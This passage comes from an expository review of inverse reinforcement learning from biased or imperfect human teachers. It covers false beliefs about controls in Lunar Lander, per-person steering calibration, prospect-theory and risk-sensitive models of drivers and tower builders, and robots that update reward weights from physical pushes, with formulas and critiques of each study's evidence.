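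If the person instead remains noisily rational while their estimates converge on the truth, the program can infer the rewards from how often they choose each option, up to a constant that it must fix in advance. The program can learn how much the person cares from their continuing mistakes, as in the two-action example from Chan and colleagues. Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer only conjectures about whether similar guarantees hold for other measures of error, such as the KL divergence between the resulting choices.

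### What these designs leave out

In all the grid-world tests, the program could represent the true reward, such as the value of a goal or the points for four colours. None tested what happens when the features omit something the teacher cares about.

The people in these studies also pursued rewards that researchers had assigned to them, either by showing points on a screen or by paying cents per point. Chan and colleagues used scripted teachers instead of human subjects. These are programs that act on a known reward. They did so because researchers cannot choose which biases a person has or independently check what the person wants. Asking people what they want does not solve this, because the same biases may distort their answers.

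Most of the simulated teachers had one bias of constant strength, but real people have several at once, and the mix may change as they get tired or learn the controls. The sliding marker in the seven-person study posed a milder form of the control problems people have with cars and robot arms. A driver's error depends on speed, delay and a feel for the brakes, and a person guiding a robot arm must push against a moving weight.

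Finally, a program for a real car or robot arm has to approximate what most of these programs computed exactly, so its own errors mix with the teacher's. Shah and colleagues blamed their neural planner for their weak results, an early sign of how hard it can be to separate the two kinds of error.

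## People controlling simulated vehicles they find hard to handle

A driver who overestimates their brakes may brake too late, but at a sensible time for the brakes they think they have. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) built a method on this idea in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. It treats actions that look bad given the real physics as nearly the best ones given the person's beliefs about the physics. They cite a classic finding from cognitive science that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia.

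In one simulation, a user moves a dot to a target in a square one unit wide. Each key press changes the dot's speed by 0.01 units per step, but the user believes that the keys set the speed directly. If the target is 0.4 units to the right, ten presses carry the dot just past it, at a speed of 0.1 units per step. The user then presses left, expecting the dot to come straight back, but it needs ten presses to stop and travels another 0.55 units before it does. A program that assumes the user understands the physics will look for a reward that makes this path sensible, such as one for reaching a target further to the right.

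### Working out what a player believes

Ordinary IRL takes the physics as given and solves for the reward. Reddy and colleagues first do the reverse, using tasks with known rewards to solve for the physics the player has in mind. They call the method inverse soft Q-learning. It assumes that the player is noisily rational, choosing action a in state s with a probability π(a | s) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

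Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summing over every next state s′

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summing over every action a

Q is the value the player sees in an action, and T is the player's internal dynamics, the probability the player assigns to each possible result of the action. The first line is the soft Bellman equation, where V is a smoothed version of the maximum used in the ordinary Bellman equation.

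A program cannot learn T by recording where the vehicle goes, because that reveals only the real physics. What the player expected to happen shows only in the choice of actions. The method therefore works as follows:

1. The player attempts several tasks with known rewards, such as landing at different sites.
2. The program sets up a separate value function Qᵢ for each task i, and a single T that all the tasks share.
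3. It adjusts the value functions and T together to make the player's recorded actions as probable as possible, while keeping every Qᵢ consistent with T through the soft Bellman equation.
4. It then keeps T fixed and uses it to interpret what the player does on new tasks.

The third step needs the soft Bellman constraint because the value functions could otherwise fit the actions perfectly and leave T free to be anything. Enforcing the constraint exactly is impractical, so the program minimises a cost that penalises violations:

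Σ −log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

The first sum runs over the recorded actions and the second over tasks, states and actions. δᵢ is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, and ρ sets how heavily that difference is weighted. When there are too many states to check, the program samples some at random.

The program needs more than one training task. If the player only ever tries to reach one target, any key press is consistent with the player expecting it to lead straight there. Adding a second target elsewhere rules out most such explanations, because the same T must also fit the player's key presses on the way to that target. Reddy and colleagues tried a second safeguard, which assumes that the player expects only results that some real action could have produced, and so treats every error as pressing the wrong button. It helped when the simulated user confused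 the buttons in the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the confusion varied from place to place.

In the dot simulation, the method used 1,000 demonstrations for each of 49 targets. It correctly recovered the user's belief that keys set the speed and that speed does not carry over from one step to the next.

### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues then recruited 12people, with an average age of 24, to play Lunar Lander. The player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a small spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, and each place was a separate training task. After 9 to 18 practice games, each person played 45 games without help and 45 with help, in an order that varied between people.

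The program compared 100 random settings of the game's physics to find which best explained the unassisted play. Game speed mattered far more than the other six parameters, and the fitted game was slower than the real one. This matched the researchers' observation that people played as though gravity were weaker than it was and often hit the ground.

To help, the program used the fitted physics to predict what the player expected each key press to do, then carried out the real action that would come closest to that result. It did not need to know where the player wanted to land.

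Players landed successfully far more often with this help (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed far less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). They also rated a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
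| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The last row is striking because the program was overriding the players' key presses.

These results are good evidence that the assistance worked, but weaker evidence that the program had found the players' beliefs. A player who knows exactly how fast the lander falls but reacts too slowly would also seem to be playing a slower game. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know the real physics but find planning with it too demanding. The help also cut the lander's average speed by 30%, and the study did not compare it with an assistant that simply made the lander more sluggish. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) tested a simpler task, steering a cursor with a gamepad. It also had only 12 participants, but it made a fuller comparison of five kinds of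 control, including one in which people set the amount of help themselves.

The models of the game's physics fitted to players' behaviour were much the same for everyone. Each player was helped by a model fitted to earlier players' unassisted games, and when Reddy and colleagues later fitted a model to that player's own games, the result was the same. Either the players misjudged the physics in the same way, or 100 candidate settings were too few to reveal their differences.

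### The reward test used a grid

The Lunar Lander study tested assistance. The researchers wrote the rewards used to train the program, which never inferred a reward from a human player.

Reddy and colleagues tested reward learning separately, with simulated users on a 7-by-7 grid. These users had the direction keys mixed up, so that pressing "left" might move them down, and they chose their moves based on these mistaken beliefs. Standard IRL, which assumed that the users knew what the keys did, failed to learn the reward. When given the learned internal dynamics (what the users believed each key did), the same algorithm recovered the reward accurately.

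This shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold. But the simulated users kept their false belief through 1,000 demonstrations per task, whereas a real person would notice within a few moves that "left" goes down. Mistakes about inertia are harder to notice, so the dot is a more realistic example than the grid, but Reddy and colleagues did not test reward learning with the dot.

The method also needs training tasks with known rewards. In principle it could learn rewards and beliefs together, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the right beliefs too hard to learn. In the grid, they tested a version of the algorithm from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016), adapted to let the user's beliefs differ from reality. This version did better than chance but much worse than their own method, which learns the beliefs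 first.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the difficulty to the usual ambiguity between bias and reward, because either a high reward or false optimism can explain the same choice. They limit the problem by assuming in advance that the demonstrator's beliefs are fairly accurate, and a parameter λ sets the strength of this assumption. Their method outperformed earlier ones in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and its policies were most robust when λ was high. A high λ suits expert demonstrators, but it would make it harder to find the large misjudgements that Reddy and colleagues were looking for.

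Some recent systems don't model users' false beliefs about the controls. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot infers a user's goal by scoring each command on how much closer it would bring the robot to each goal, minus the effort. This assumes that users choose commands for their actual effects, so a user who misjudges the controls will seem either careless or interested in a different goal.

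### A cloned pilot

Hong and colleagues, whose theorems link errors in the model of the teacher to errors in the inferred reward, inferred a reward from a model of real players. They collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, apparently colleagues at Berkeley, since the acknowledgements thank two research groups there for providing demonstrations. They pooled the games, trained a policy to imitate them by behaviour cloning, and used that policy as the teacher.

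Like the players in the earlier study, these people did not properly account for gravity. When the landing pad was off to one side, they tended to hit the ground before reaching it. If a program infers the pad's location by assuming that people fly competently, its estimate will tend to be too close to the crash site.

The unknown reward was the position of the pad, a number between 0 and 1. To imitate an engineer gradually improving a model of the teacher, Hong and colleagues mixed two pilots:

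assumed model = α × cloned human pilot + (1 − α) × near-optimal pilot

As α rose, the error in the inferred pad position fell, and no small error in the model produced a very wrong reward. This is encouraging because the clone had whatever mixture of faults the ten people had, rather than one bias that a researcher had programmed.

However, the better models were better because they included the policy that produced the data. At α = 1, the assumed model is exactly that policy, so the program should find the pad if it has enough data. The model's KL divergence from the clone was also certain to fall, since for any two pilots it is at most (1 − α) times its value at α = 0. The fall in the reward error was not guaranteed in this way, so it is the only real finding.

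Even if the clone's share, α, is only 0.1, the model gives every action at least a tenth of the probability that the clone gives it, so it never assigns a near-zero probability to a common human mistake. This protects against the kind of overconfidence that caused much of the error in the grid-world experiments. A model that an engineer builds from psychological theory may lack this protection. It might get gravity right and reaction times wrong, and this experiment doesn't show how that would affect the reward error.

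The reward was also unusually easy to learn. A pilot who steers right probably wants to land on the right, even if the flying is poor. A driver's reward usually involves trade-offs, such as how much speed is worth how much distance, which are much harder to infer from a clumsy manoeuvre. Having only one position to find also removes several ambiguities that affect reward learning, including uncertainty about the scale of the weights.

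Training a model to imitate the players required games in which the researchers already knew where the landing pad was. The model also pooled data from all ten people, so it represents an average pilot and may not fly like any of them.

### Measuring each person's steering habits

MIND MELD, a method developed by researchers at Georgia Tech, uses tasks with known answers to measure how each person errs when teaching a car by correcting it. In the standard form of this teaching, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the car drives itself while the teacher turns a steering wheel to show what it should be doing, and the program retrains the car on all the corrections so far. This avoids the drift that affects behaviour cloning, because the teacher also labels the situations that the car's own mistakes lead to. But the corrections are often poor. Some people turn the wheel too far and others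 not far enough, and some turn it too late and others too early.

To measure these habits, the researchers show each person recorded drives and ask for corrections. A planner has found a collision-free path to the goal from each point, and a controller has converted it into the correct wheel angle. A neural network then learns to predict the difference between the person's steering and the correct steering. It takes in the person's steering just before and after each moment, which helps it detect late turns. It also takes in a few numbers that describe the person's style. For a new teacher, the program keeps the network fixed and adjusts those numbers until its predictions fit the teacher's calibration drives.

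In a pilot study, *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) trained the network on 34 people. Its corrections brought their steering 63% closer to the correct steering on a drive held back from training. The main study, *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022), trained the network on 76 people and tested it on 42 others. On the calibration drives, the improvement was 55% for the 76 people and 37.6% for the other 42, and the lower figure is the relevant one for a new teacher because the network had not been trained on those people.

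Each of the 42 people then taught a simulated car to reach a large orange ball without hitting obstacles, using MIND MELD, ordinary DAgger and behaviour cloning in random order. With MIND MELD, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with DAgger and 2.6 times as often as with cloning. After seven rounds of teaching, every car taught with MIND MELD had reached the ball at least once, which was not true of DAgger or cloning. MIND MELD's advantage over DAgger was larger for people whose steering corrections tended to come later (r = 0.36, p = 0.017).

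MIND MELD corrects the teacher's action labels and trains a policy on them. It does not learn a reward, so the car cannot use the teacher's goals to plan in a very different setting. The test task resembled the calibration drives, so it did not show how the policy would perform in such a setting.

The method also assumes that the planner's path is the only right one for each calibration drive. One example from the pilot study is a driver who prefers the scenic route to the fastest one. If someone swings wide around obstacles because they like more room, the network may treat this as turning the wheel too far and remove it. That would discard a preference that reward learning is meant to find. Calibration separates habits from preferences only if the person fully accepts the goal of the calibration task.

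*Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) describes a later version that gives people feedback on their teaching habits. In driving-simulator experiments, feedback from the robot reduced two kinds of error in people's demonstrations (p < 0.001), and the robot then learned new tasks better (p = 0.045). This version can also estimate a person's errors during teaching without knowing the right answers.

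### Inertia, timing and practice

Unlike a move on most grids, an action in a vehicle has effects that continue after the person makes it, and people have to judge for how long. In *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022) studied this by having people use a joystick to steer through a virtual landscape to a target they had briefly seen. The controls varied from responsive, as on an ordinary road, to sluggish, as on ice. People adapted only partly to these differences, and travelled further when the controls were sluggish.

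The researchers estimated how sluggish each person believed the controls to be, then recalculated where the person would have stopped if that belief had been true. In the recalculated results, error was no longer linked to sluggishness. The test was partly circular, because the researchers had chosen the estimates to make these errors small. But when people could see their own motion, an alternative model in which people ignored changes in sluggishness fitted much worse. This is more direct evidence of false beliefs about inertia than the Lunar Lander study, because slow reactions are less likely to explain the errors in the joystick task.

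Timing matters much more in a driving simulator than on a grid where the marker waits for the next key press. At 20 metres per second, a driver who reacts half a second late turns the wheel ten metres too far down the road. IRL normally judges an action by the state in which it occurs, so it treats a turn that was right for an earlier point as one the driver chose for the later point. If the driver is late at every obstacle, a program may infer that the driver does not mind passing close to them.

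People also improve with practice, while the method of Reddy and colleagues assumes that a player's beliefs stay fixed. They consider this reasonable for someone who has had some practice but still finds the controls difficult. *Internal models in active self-motion estimation* (van Helvert, Selen and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt it. In this study, 26 people sat on a sled in the dark and used a steering wheel to move it to a remembered target, while the experimenters changed how strongly the sled responded to the wheel. People relied more on their experience from the previous trial when the response drifted gradually than when it changed unpredictably. When it suddenly rose by 40%, they adjusted within the same movement. After every trial, they saw how far they had missed by. Participants in the joystick study received no such feedback, which may be why their errors persisted.

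When a program fits a player's beliefs to 45 games, the result may be an average of several stages of learning. Hong and colleagues stopped training their Lunar Lander pilot early to simulate a teacher who was still learning, and found that the error in the inferred reward grew with the gap between this pilot and the fully trained one. With a human learner that gap keeps changing, so a calibration from the first ten minutes may be wrong an hour later. *SimCoachCorpus* (2025) contains recordings of 29 people who each drove a simulated race car for about 90 minutes, 15 of them with a professional coach. Because the drivers stayed on the same kind of task as they gained experience, the recordings could help researchers distinguish a change in skill from a change in what a driver wants.

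## Human choices under risk at a traffic light and beside a robot arm

A person can understand the controls perfectly and still not know whether a traffic light will turn red or the car in front will brake. In such cases, the noisily rational model scores each option by its expected reward, the average reward of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Whatever the rationality coefficient, the model never predicts that people will choose an option more often than one with a higher expected reward. If most people choose the option with the lower expected reward from a pair, the model's closest prediction is an even split, which requires a coefficient of zero.

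In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) argued that robots will often meet people who make suboptimal choices under risk. They modeled these choices with cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. They tested the model on people deciding what to do at a yellow light and people building towers of cups with a robot arm.

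### How prospect theory changes the model

The theory first replaces each reward R with a perceived value:

v(R) = R^a if R is zero or more

v(R) = −λ(−R)^b if R is negative

The exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1. When they are below 1, the difference between 100 and 110 points feels smaller than the difference between 0 and 10. A λ above 1 makes a loss count for more than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion.

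The theory then replaces each probability p with a weight:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

The weight equals the probability when g = 1. At the lower values usually estimated for people, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. If an option has several possible gains, the theory ranks them from best to worst and applies w to the probability of getting each gain or a better one. Each gain's weight is the increase in w when that gain is included. Losses work the same way, starting from the worst and using a separate exponent. Kwon and colleagues rescale the weights to add up to one.

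Finally, the model multiplies each perceived value by its weight, adds up the results for each option, and applies the noisily rational rule to the totals. The modeled person still makes random errors, but the underlying ranking is distorted, so an option with a worse average outcome can become the most likely choice. This model has six adjustable numbers, while the noisily rational model has one.

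### Two towers, worked through

*Modeling risky humans*, the researchers' own summary from Stanford AI Lab, reports that a stable tower in the cup-stacking task always earned 20 points. An unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it fell 80% of the time and then earned nothing. The expected reward was therefore 20 points for the stable tower and 0.2 × 105 = 21 points for the unstable one. In preliminary studies, according to the same summary, people chose the stable tower 84% of the time.

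Prospect theory does not automatically predict this. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the values that Tversky and Kahneman reported for gains as a = 0.88 and g = 0.61. With that g, a 20% chance counts as 26%, which makes the unstable tower more attractive.

| Value exponent a | Weighting exponent g | Stable tower | Unstable tower | Preferred |
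|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20.0 | 21.0 | Unstable |
| 0.88 | 1 | 14.0 | 12.0 | Stable |
| 0.88 | 0.61 | 14.0 | 15.7 | Unstable |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 4.5 | 2.7 | Stable |

With g at 0.61, the stable tower wins only if a is below about 0.81. The explanation therefore depends on the fitted parameters, and many combinations fit equally well because one percentage cannot determine three numbers. For example, the second and last rows both reproduce the 84% exactly, with rationality coefficients of 0.85 and 0.92 respectively.

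Choosing the stable tower may not be a mistake. The second row involves no distortion of probability, only points that matter less the more of them a person has, and economists treat that as an ordinary preference. Even someone who cares only about the total has some reason to choose the stable tower, because over 12 towers, always building the unstable one would beat always building the stable one only 44% of the time.

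### Thirty people at a yellow light

For the driving study, Kwon and colleagues recruited 30 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person imagined approaching a yellow light on the way to return a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would make them return the car late, which also carried a fine.

The chance of the light turning red was either 5% or 95%. Some questions didn't mention this chance, some stated the percentage, and some described what had happened to earlier drivers (for example, 19 of 380 who accelerated had met a red light). People had either eight seconds or unlimited time to answer.

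Most people stopped in every condition. At 95%, stopping was the better choice, and the two models fitted the answers about equally well (p = 0.67). At 5%, accelerating had the higher expected reward, and the prospect model fitted much better (p < 0.001). Kwon and colleagues measured fit by the logarithm of the KL divergence between the real and predicted shares of each choice, so lower is better. Across all conditions, the prospect model averaged −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3, or divergences of roughly 0.003 and 0.04. In separate questions where one option was far better on average, people chose it 93% of the time, so they had probably understood the task.

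In the fitted prospect model, the cautious drivers overestimated the chance of a red light and undervalued getting through. But they may have disliked running a red light, whatever the fine. A 5% chance of a $500 ticket costs $25 on average, and someone who would give up more than that to avoid endangering others has not misjudged anything. The study cannot separate these explanations because it assumes that people cared only about the fines.

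Kwon and colleagues also simulated drivers who mostly accelerated when the light was 95% likely to turn red. The prospect model fitted these drivers too, and the researchers took this as evidence that its advantage was not limited to cautious people. But a model that can fit both cautious and reckless choices gains little support from fitting either kind alone.

### Building towers with a robot arm

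Another 50 people, 36 of them from Mechanical Turk and 14 from Stanford, took part in the online tower study. They saw how many points each tower was worth and watched five videos of each kind of tower being built. All five stable towers stood, and one of the five unstable ones did. Most people then chose the stable tower.

The prospect model scored −8.7 on the same logarithmic measure, a nearly perfect fit, against −1.3 for the noisily rational model. Predicting an even split would also score about −1.3 when 84% of people choose one option. Neither result is surprising, since the prospect model had enough free parameters to match any percentage and the noisily rational model could not go above 50% for the stable tower. Kwon and colleagues also fitted and scored the models on the same choices. The reported significance (p < 0.001) adds little, because the test seems to have compared fits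 rather than people. It had 29 degrees of freedom, which matches the 30 sets of parameters the fitting procedure sampled, not the 50 people in the study.

The laboratory study gives better evidence that the prediction was useful. Ten people from Stanford built towers beside a Fetch robot with a seven-jointed arm. Six of them had worked with the robot before. The robot had to guess which cup its partner would take and reach for a different one. After ten practice rounds, each person built one tower with the robot using the noisily rational model and one with it using the prospect model.

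People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The robot using the noisily rational model predicted the unstable tower, so it often reached for the cup its partner wanted and had to replan. When the robot used the prospect model, pairs finished sooner (t(9) = 2.89, p < 0.05) and the robot's hand travelled a shorter distance (t(9) = 2.24, p < 0.05). Kwon and colleagues treated the shorter path as a sign of safety, because interfering with the person made the robot take longer routes. People also felt they worked more efficiently with this robot, but their preference for it fell just short of significance (p < 0.07).

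The benefit came from predicting that people would build the stable tower. A much simpler robot could have done that by counting which towers earlier people had built, but the study did not include one. Prospect theory's extra parameters would be justified if it could predict choices in situations where no such counts were available yet.

A small maze study in the paper's appendix tested this more directly. Seventeen people each played two games on maps of 17 by 15 squares. They had a 95% chance of being on one map and a 5% chance of being on another with the same walls but different rewards. The researchers fitted both models to each person's moves in one game and tested the models on the other game. The prospect model predicted better (p < 0.05).

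In one maze, 12 of the 17 people gave up a certain 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. Tversky and Kahneman's values predict this gamble, since they make a 5% chance count as 13%. In another choice, 15 people avoided a 5% risk of losing 10 points, although the risky route was worth more on average. The mazes also involved sequences of moves, whereas the traffic light and the towers each involved a single decision. The strongest test of the model took place in a grid world, which slightly weakens the case against using them.

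In all these studies, the robot or program had access to the rewards and probabilities the person faced. Kwon and colleagues used them to predict choices, but acknowledge that a robot will not always have them. They also warn that a model with more parameters can overfit when data are scarce. None of the studies shows that a robot could infer how much someone values points by watching them choose a tower.

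### Learning costs and attitudes to risk together

A driver who hangs back may be afraid that the car in front will brake, or may just like a large gap. Ordinary IRL assumes that the driver cares only about the average outcome, so it has to explain fear of braking as a liking for gaps. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, proposed in 2017 to learn both the driver's costs and the driver's attitude to risk. (A cost is a reward with its sign reversed.)

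They describe attitudes to risk with coherent risk measures, which come from finance. Such a measure, ρ, turns an uncertain cost Z into a single number and obeys four rules:

1. If one cost is never higher than another, whatever happens, its risk is no higher.
2. Adding a fixed amount to a cost adds the same amount to its risk.
3. Doubling a cost doubles its risk, and the same holds for any other scaling.
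4. The risk of two costs together is no more than the sum of their separate risks, so spreading risks never hurts.

The plain average obeys these rules. So does the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, an example of a measure called conditional value at risk. A theorem shows that, when there are finitely many possible outcomes, every coherent measure has the form

ρ(Z) = max over q in P of Σ q(i) Z(i), summing over every outcome i

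Here P is a set of probability distributions. The person judges each plan by its average cost under the distribution in P that makes that average highest. If P contains only the true probabilities, the person is risk-neutral. If P contains every possible distribution, the person considers only the worst outcome.

Suppose following closely carries a penalty of 10 if the leader brakes and none otherwise, while hanging back always carries a penalty of 4. If the leader brakes 30% of the time, a risk-neutral driver compares an expected penalty of 3 with 4 and follows closely. A driver whose set of braking probabilities runs from 50% to 85% uses the worst case, compares 8.5 with 4, and hangs back.

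A set of distributions can also represent a dislike of unknown odds. In a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn, whether the prize is for drawing red or for drawing black. No single guess about the second urn explains both choices. Someone who thinks it could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 red balls, and judges each bet by the worst case, would make both.

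The 2017 method uses timing to separate a driver's costs from the driver's attitude to risk. Once the leader has started a manoeuvre, the driver faces no uncertainty until the next one, so the driver's reaction reveals the costs. The driver's actions just before a manoeuvre then reveal the attitude to risk. Each observed choice rules out part of the space of possible distributions. The method never restores what it has ruled out, so if a driver becomes less cautious halfway through, it still treats the driver as cautious.

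### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Majumdar and colleagues tested this with ten people who used a joystick to follow a car that chose a manoeuvre at random every two seconds. After the participants had practised, the researchers fitted the model to one minute of driving and tested it on another. The new method predicted following distance better than a risk-neutral version of IRL for eight of the ten people, with an improvement of about 30% in the best case.

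For participant 9, however, the error doubled, from 5.6 to 11.6. The fitted set covered almost every possible distribution, and the researchers thought this participant might have needed to supply more data. This increase cancels most of the gains elsewhere, so the average errors over all ten people were close, at 5.85 for the new method and 5.96 for the risk-neutral one.

In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in a commercial driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Ten people followed the lead car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the lead car carried on as before (30% probability), accelerated (30%), braked (30%) or changed lanes (10%). The drivers knew the possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities.

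The revised method assumes that drivers look two manoeuvres ahead and are noisily rational about the risk-adjusted cost. It searches for the cost weights and the set P that make one minute of driving most probable. In a further minute of driving, it predicted following distance better than the risk-neutral method did for all ten people, by 2.6% to 22%, with an average of 10.6%.

The largest improvement was for participant 2, who stayed about six car lengths behind. In this driver's fitted set, the chance of braking ranged from roughly 50% to 85%. When the gap fell below four lengths, the model correctly predicted that the driver would brake, while the risk-neutral model predicted that the driver would get even closer. The risk-neutral model did better at a few moments when the cars were far apart and errors mattered less.

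This might be an attitude to risk or a false belief. After a couple of minutes behind an erratic car, a driver could believe that it brakes most of the time. The set P can represent either, just as the apparent false beliefs about physics in the Lunar Lander study could equally have been slow reactions. Participant 5 is even harder to interpret, because the fitted set gave braking a very low probability, yet this driver often slowed down in advance.

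The assumption about risk also changed the learned costs, by very different amounts for these two drivers:

| What the driver avoids | Participant 2, risk-sensitive | Participant 2, risk-neutral | Participant 5, risk-sensitive | Participant 5, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being too close | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Being too far behind | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Differing in speed | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
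| Jerky acceleration | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The same minute of participant 5's driving yields two sets of weights, one in which staying near the leader matters most by far and one in which it matters less than matching speed. Behind a calmer leader, a car using one set would drive quite differently from a car using the other. The risk-sensitive model's predictions were about 13% better for this driver, but nobody knew the true weights. Singh and colleagues told people what to aim for but not how much risk to accept to stay close, and they did not test the weights in a new situation. The drivers may also have been bolder than they would be on a road, because a crash in the simulator hurt no one.

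Even so, this test was more demanding than most at the time. For example, *Gradient-based inverse risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* (2017) tested its method on a grid world and a model of ride-sharing passengers built from a company's prices and travel times.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on prospect theory in robotics still relies on simulated people. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, built a program that infers a partner's attitude to risk while the two cooperate. It coordinated better with simulated partners than a program that assumed they were rational. In driving, the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes prospect models as hard to calibrate from driving data and limited to single decisions. *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk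 Scenarios* (2025) instead modelled drivers in a simulator as gathering evidence until it crosses a threshold and then acting. The threshold depends partly on the driver's sensitivity to risk. The model predicts emergency manoeuvres and does not learn a reward.

Tung and colleagues learn a reward from comparisons between actions with uncertain results. In their simulation, a robot moves among pedestrians, and a scripted teacher compares its possible actions. The program estimates the reward weights and the teacher's prospect-theory parameters together. When the teacher followed prospect theory, this program chose better actions than a simpler one that modeled the teacher as averaging over the possible results. When the teacher did average, the simpler program did better, because the extra parameters made learning less efficient. Tung and colleagues have not yet tested the method with people.

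If a robot can learn how a person misjudges risk, someone will have to decide whether it should correct for the error when it plans. A person who exaggerates the risk of a collision will want the robot to keep well clear of pedestrians. A robot that corrects for the exaggeration may pass closer to pedestrians than that person would accept.

In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot study with ten participants. Each held the handle of a robot that would either help them reach a target or pull the handle sideways. A screen showed the chance of a sideways pull, from 10% to 90%. Before each movement, participants could relax or brace against the pull. Bracing took effort but protected them from missing the target.

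Five people braced almost regardless of the odds, and one explained, "I trust myself more than the robot". The other five braced more often as the chance of a pull rose. At 10% they typically braced on fewer than a tenth of trials, and at 90% more than half of them braced on more than nine tenths. Lin and colleagues call this broadly consistent with prospect theory, but the theory's usual weighting curve exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks large ones, the opposite of what these choices suggest. The pattern can be explained without any distortion of probabilities. If bracing is worthwhile only when the chance of a pull exceeds, say, 60%, a sensible person will almost never brace at 10% and almost always brace at 90%.

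The prospect model, with four fitted numbers per person, described the choices about as well as a standard statistical curve with two. Its probability parameters also changed considerably when the fitting started from different values. For the five people who nearly always braced, the fitted penalty for effort was the lowest value allowed, but a person who distrusted the robot may have found bracing as tiring as everyone else did.

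## Learning from people who push and correct a robot

People may brace against a robot to resist its movements, but they also push it to change what it is doing. Someone sitting beside a robot arm that is carrying coffee over a laptop, for example, may push the arm aside. Most robots that work close to people respond with impedance control, in which the arm gives way like a spring and then returns to its planned path. Because the robot doesn't learn from the push, the person has to keep pushing.

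*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argued that such a push is information about how the robot should do its task. If a person intervenes, the robot's reward function is probably wrong. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) set out the full method, in which the robot updates its reward function during the movement and replans what remains.

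### From a push to new weights

The robot starts with a guess at the reward weights, w, and plans the path ξ_R that scores best under them. After a push, it does the following:

1. It estimates the path the person would have preferred, ξ_H, by bending the planned path in the direction of the push.
2. It adds up the features along each path, giving the totals Φ(ξ_H) and Φ(ξ_R).
3. It shifts the weights by the difference between these totals.
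4. It plans a new path with the new weights.

The formula for the first step is

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U

U contains the push at the moment it happened and zero at every other moment. The number μ converts force into movement, and the matrix A ties each point on the path to its neighbours, so that the arm does not jump to a new position and straight back. With the matrix that Losey and colleagues used, the bend shrinks steadily from the point of the push to zero at the start and the goal. If a push turns one joint by 10 degrees halfway along the path, the bent path turns it by 5 degrees a quarter of the way along.

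The third step is

w_new = w + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

where α sets the size of the shift. This rule comes from a noisily rational model in which the person weighs a better path against the effort of pushing. Losey and colleagues approximate the model's sum over all possible paths, which leaves the probability of the push proportional to exp(w · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]), apart from an effort term that does not depend on w. On its own, this expression would favour ever larger weights. Multiplying it by a bell-shaped prior centred on the current weights prevents that, and the most probable weights are then exactly w_new, with α as the variance of the prior.

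The rule omits the rationality coefficient β because it would only multiply the feature difference, as α already does. Keeping α fixed therefore means treating every push as equally reliable. The rule also includes no test for whether the weights are right, so learning stops only when the person is satisfied and stops pushing.

These shortcuts let the robot respond while the person is still touching it. In a simulation small enough for a fuller calculation, which kept a probability for each possible reward, the shortcuts raised normalised regret only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.62.

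A robot could also follow the bent path without updating its reward. In a simulated task with a laptop to avoid, a robot that learned the reward kept clear of the laptop unaided after four corrections, while one that only bent its path needed more corrections. If someone pushes the arm closer to one table, a robot that learned the reward will also move closer to a second table later in the task.

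### An awkward push, worked through

Suppose the robot can adjust two weights, one for the cup's height above the table and one for its distance from the person. They start at 0 and 0.5, and α is 1. (A fixed weight on path length stops the arm from wandering.) The person is happy with the distance but wants the cup lower, so the weight on height should become negative. The table shows three ways of pushing the arm down and two ways of learning from each.

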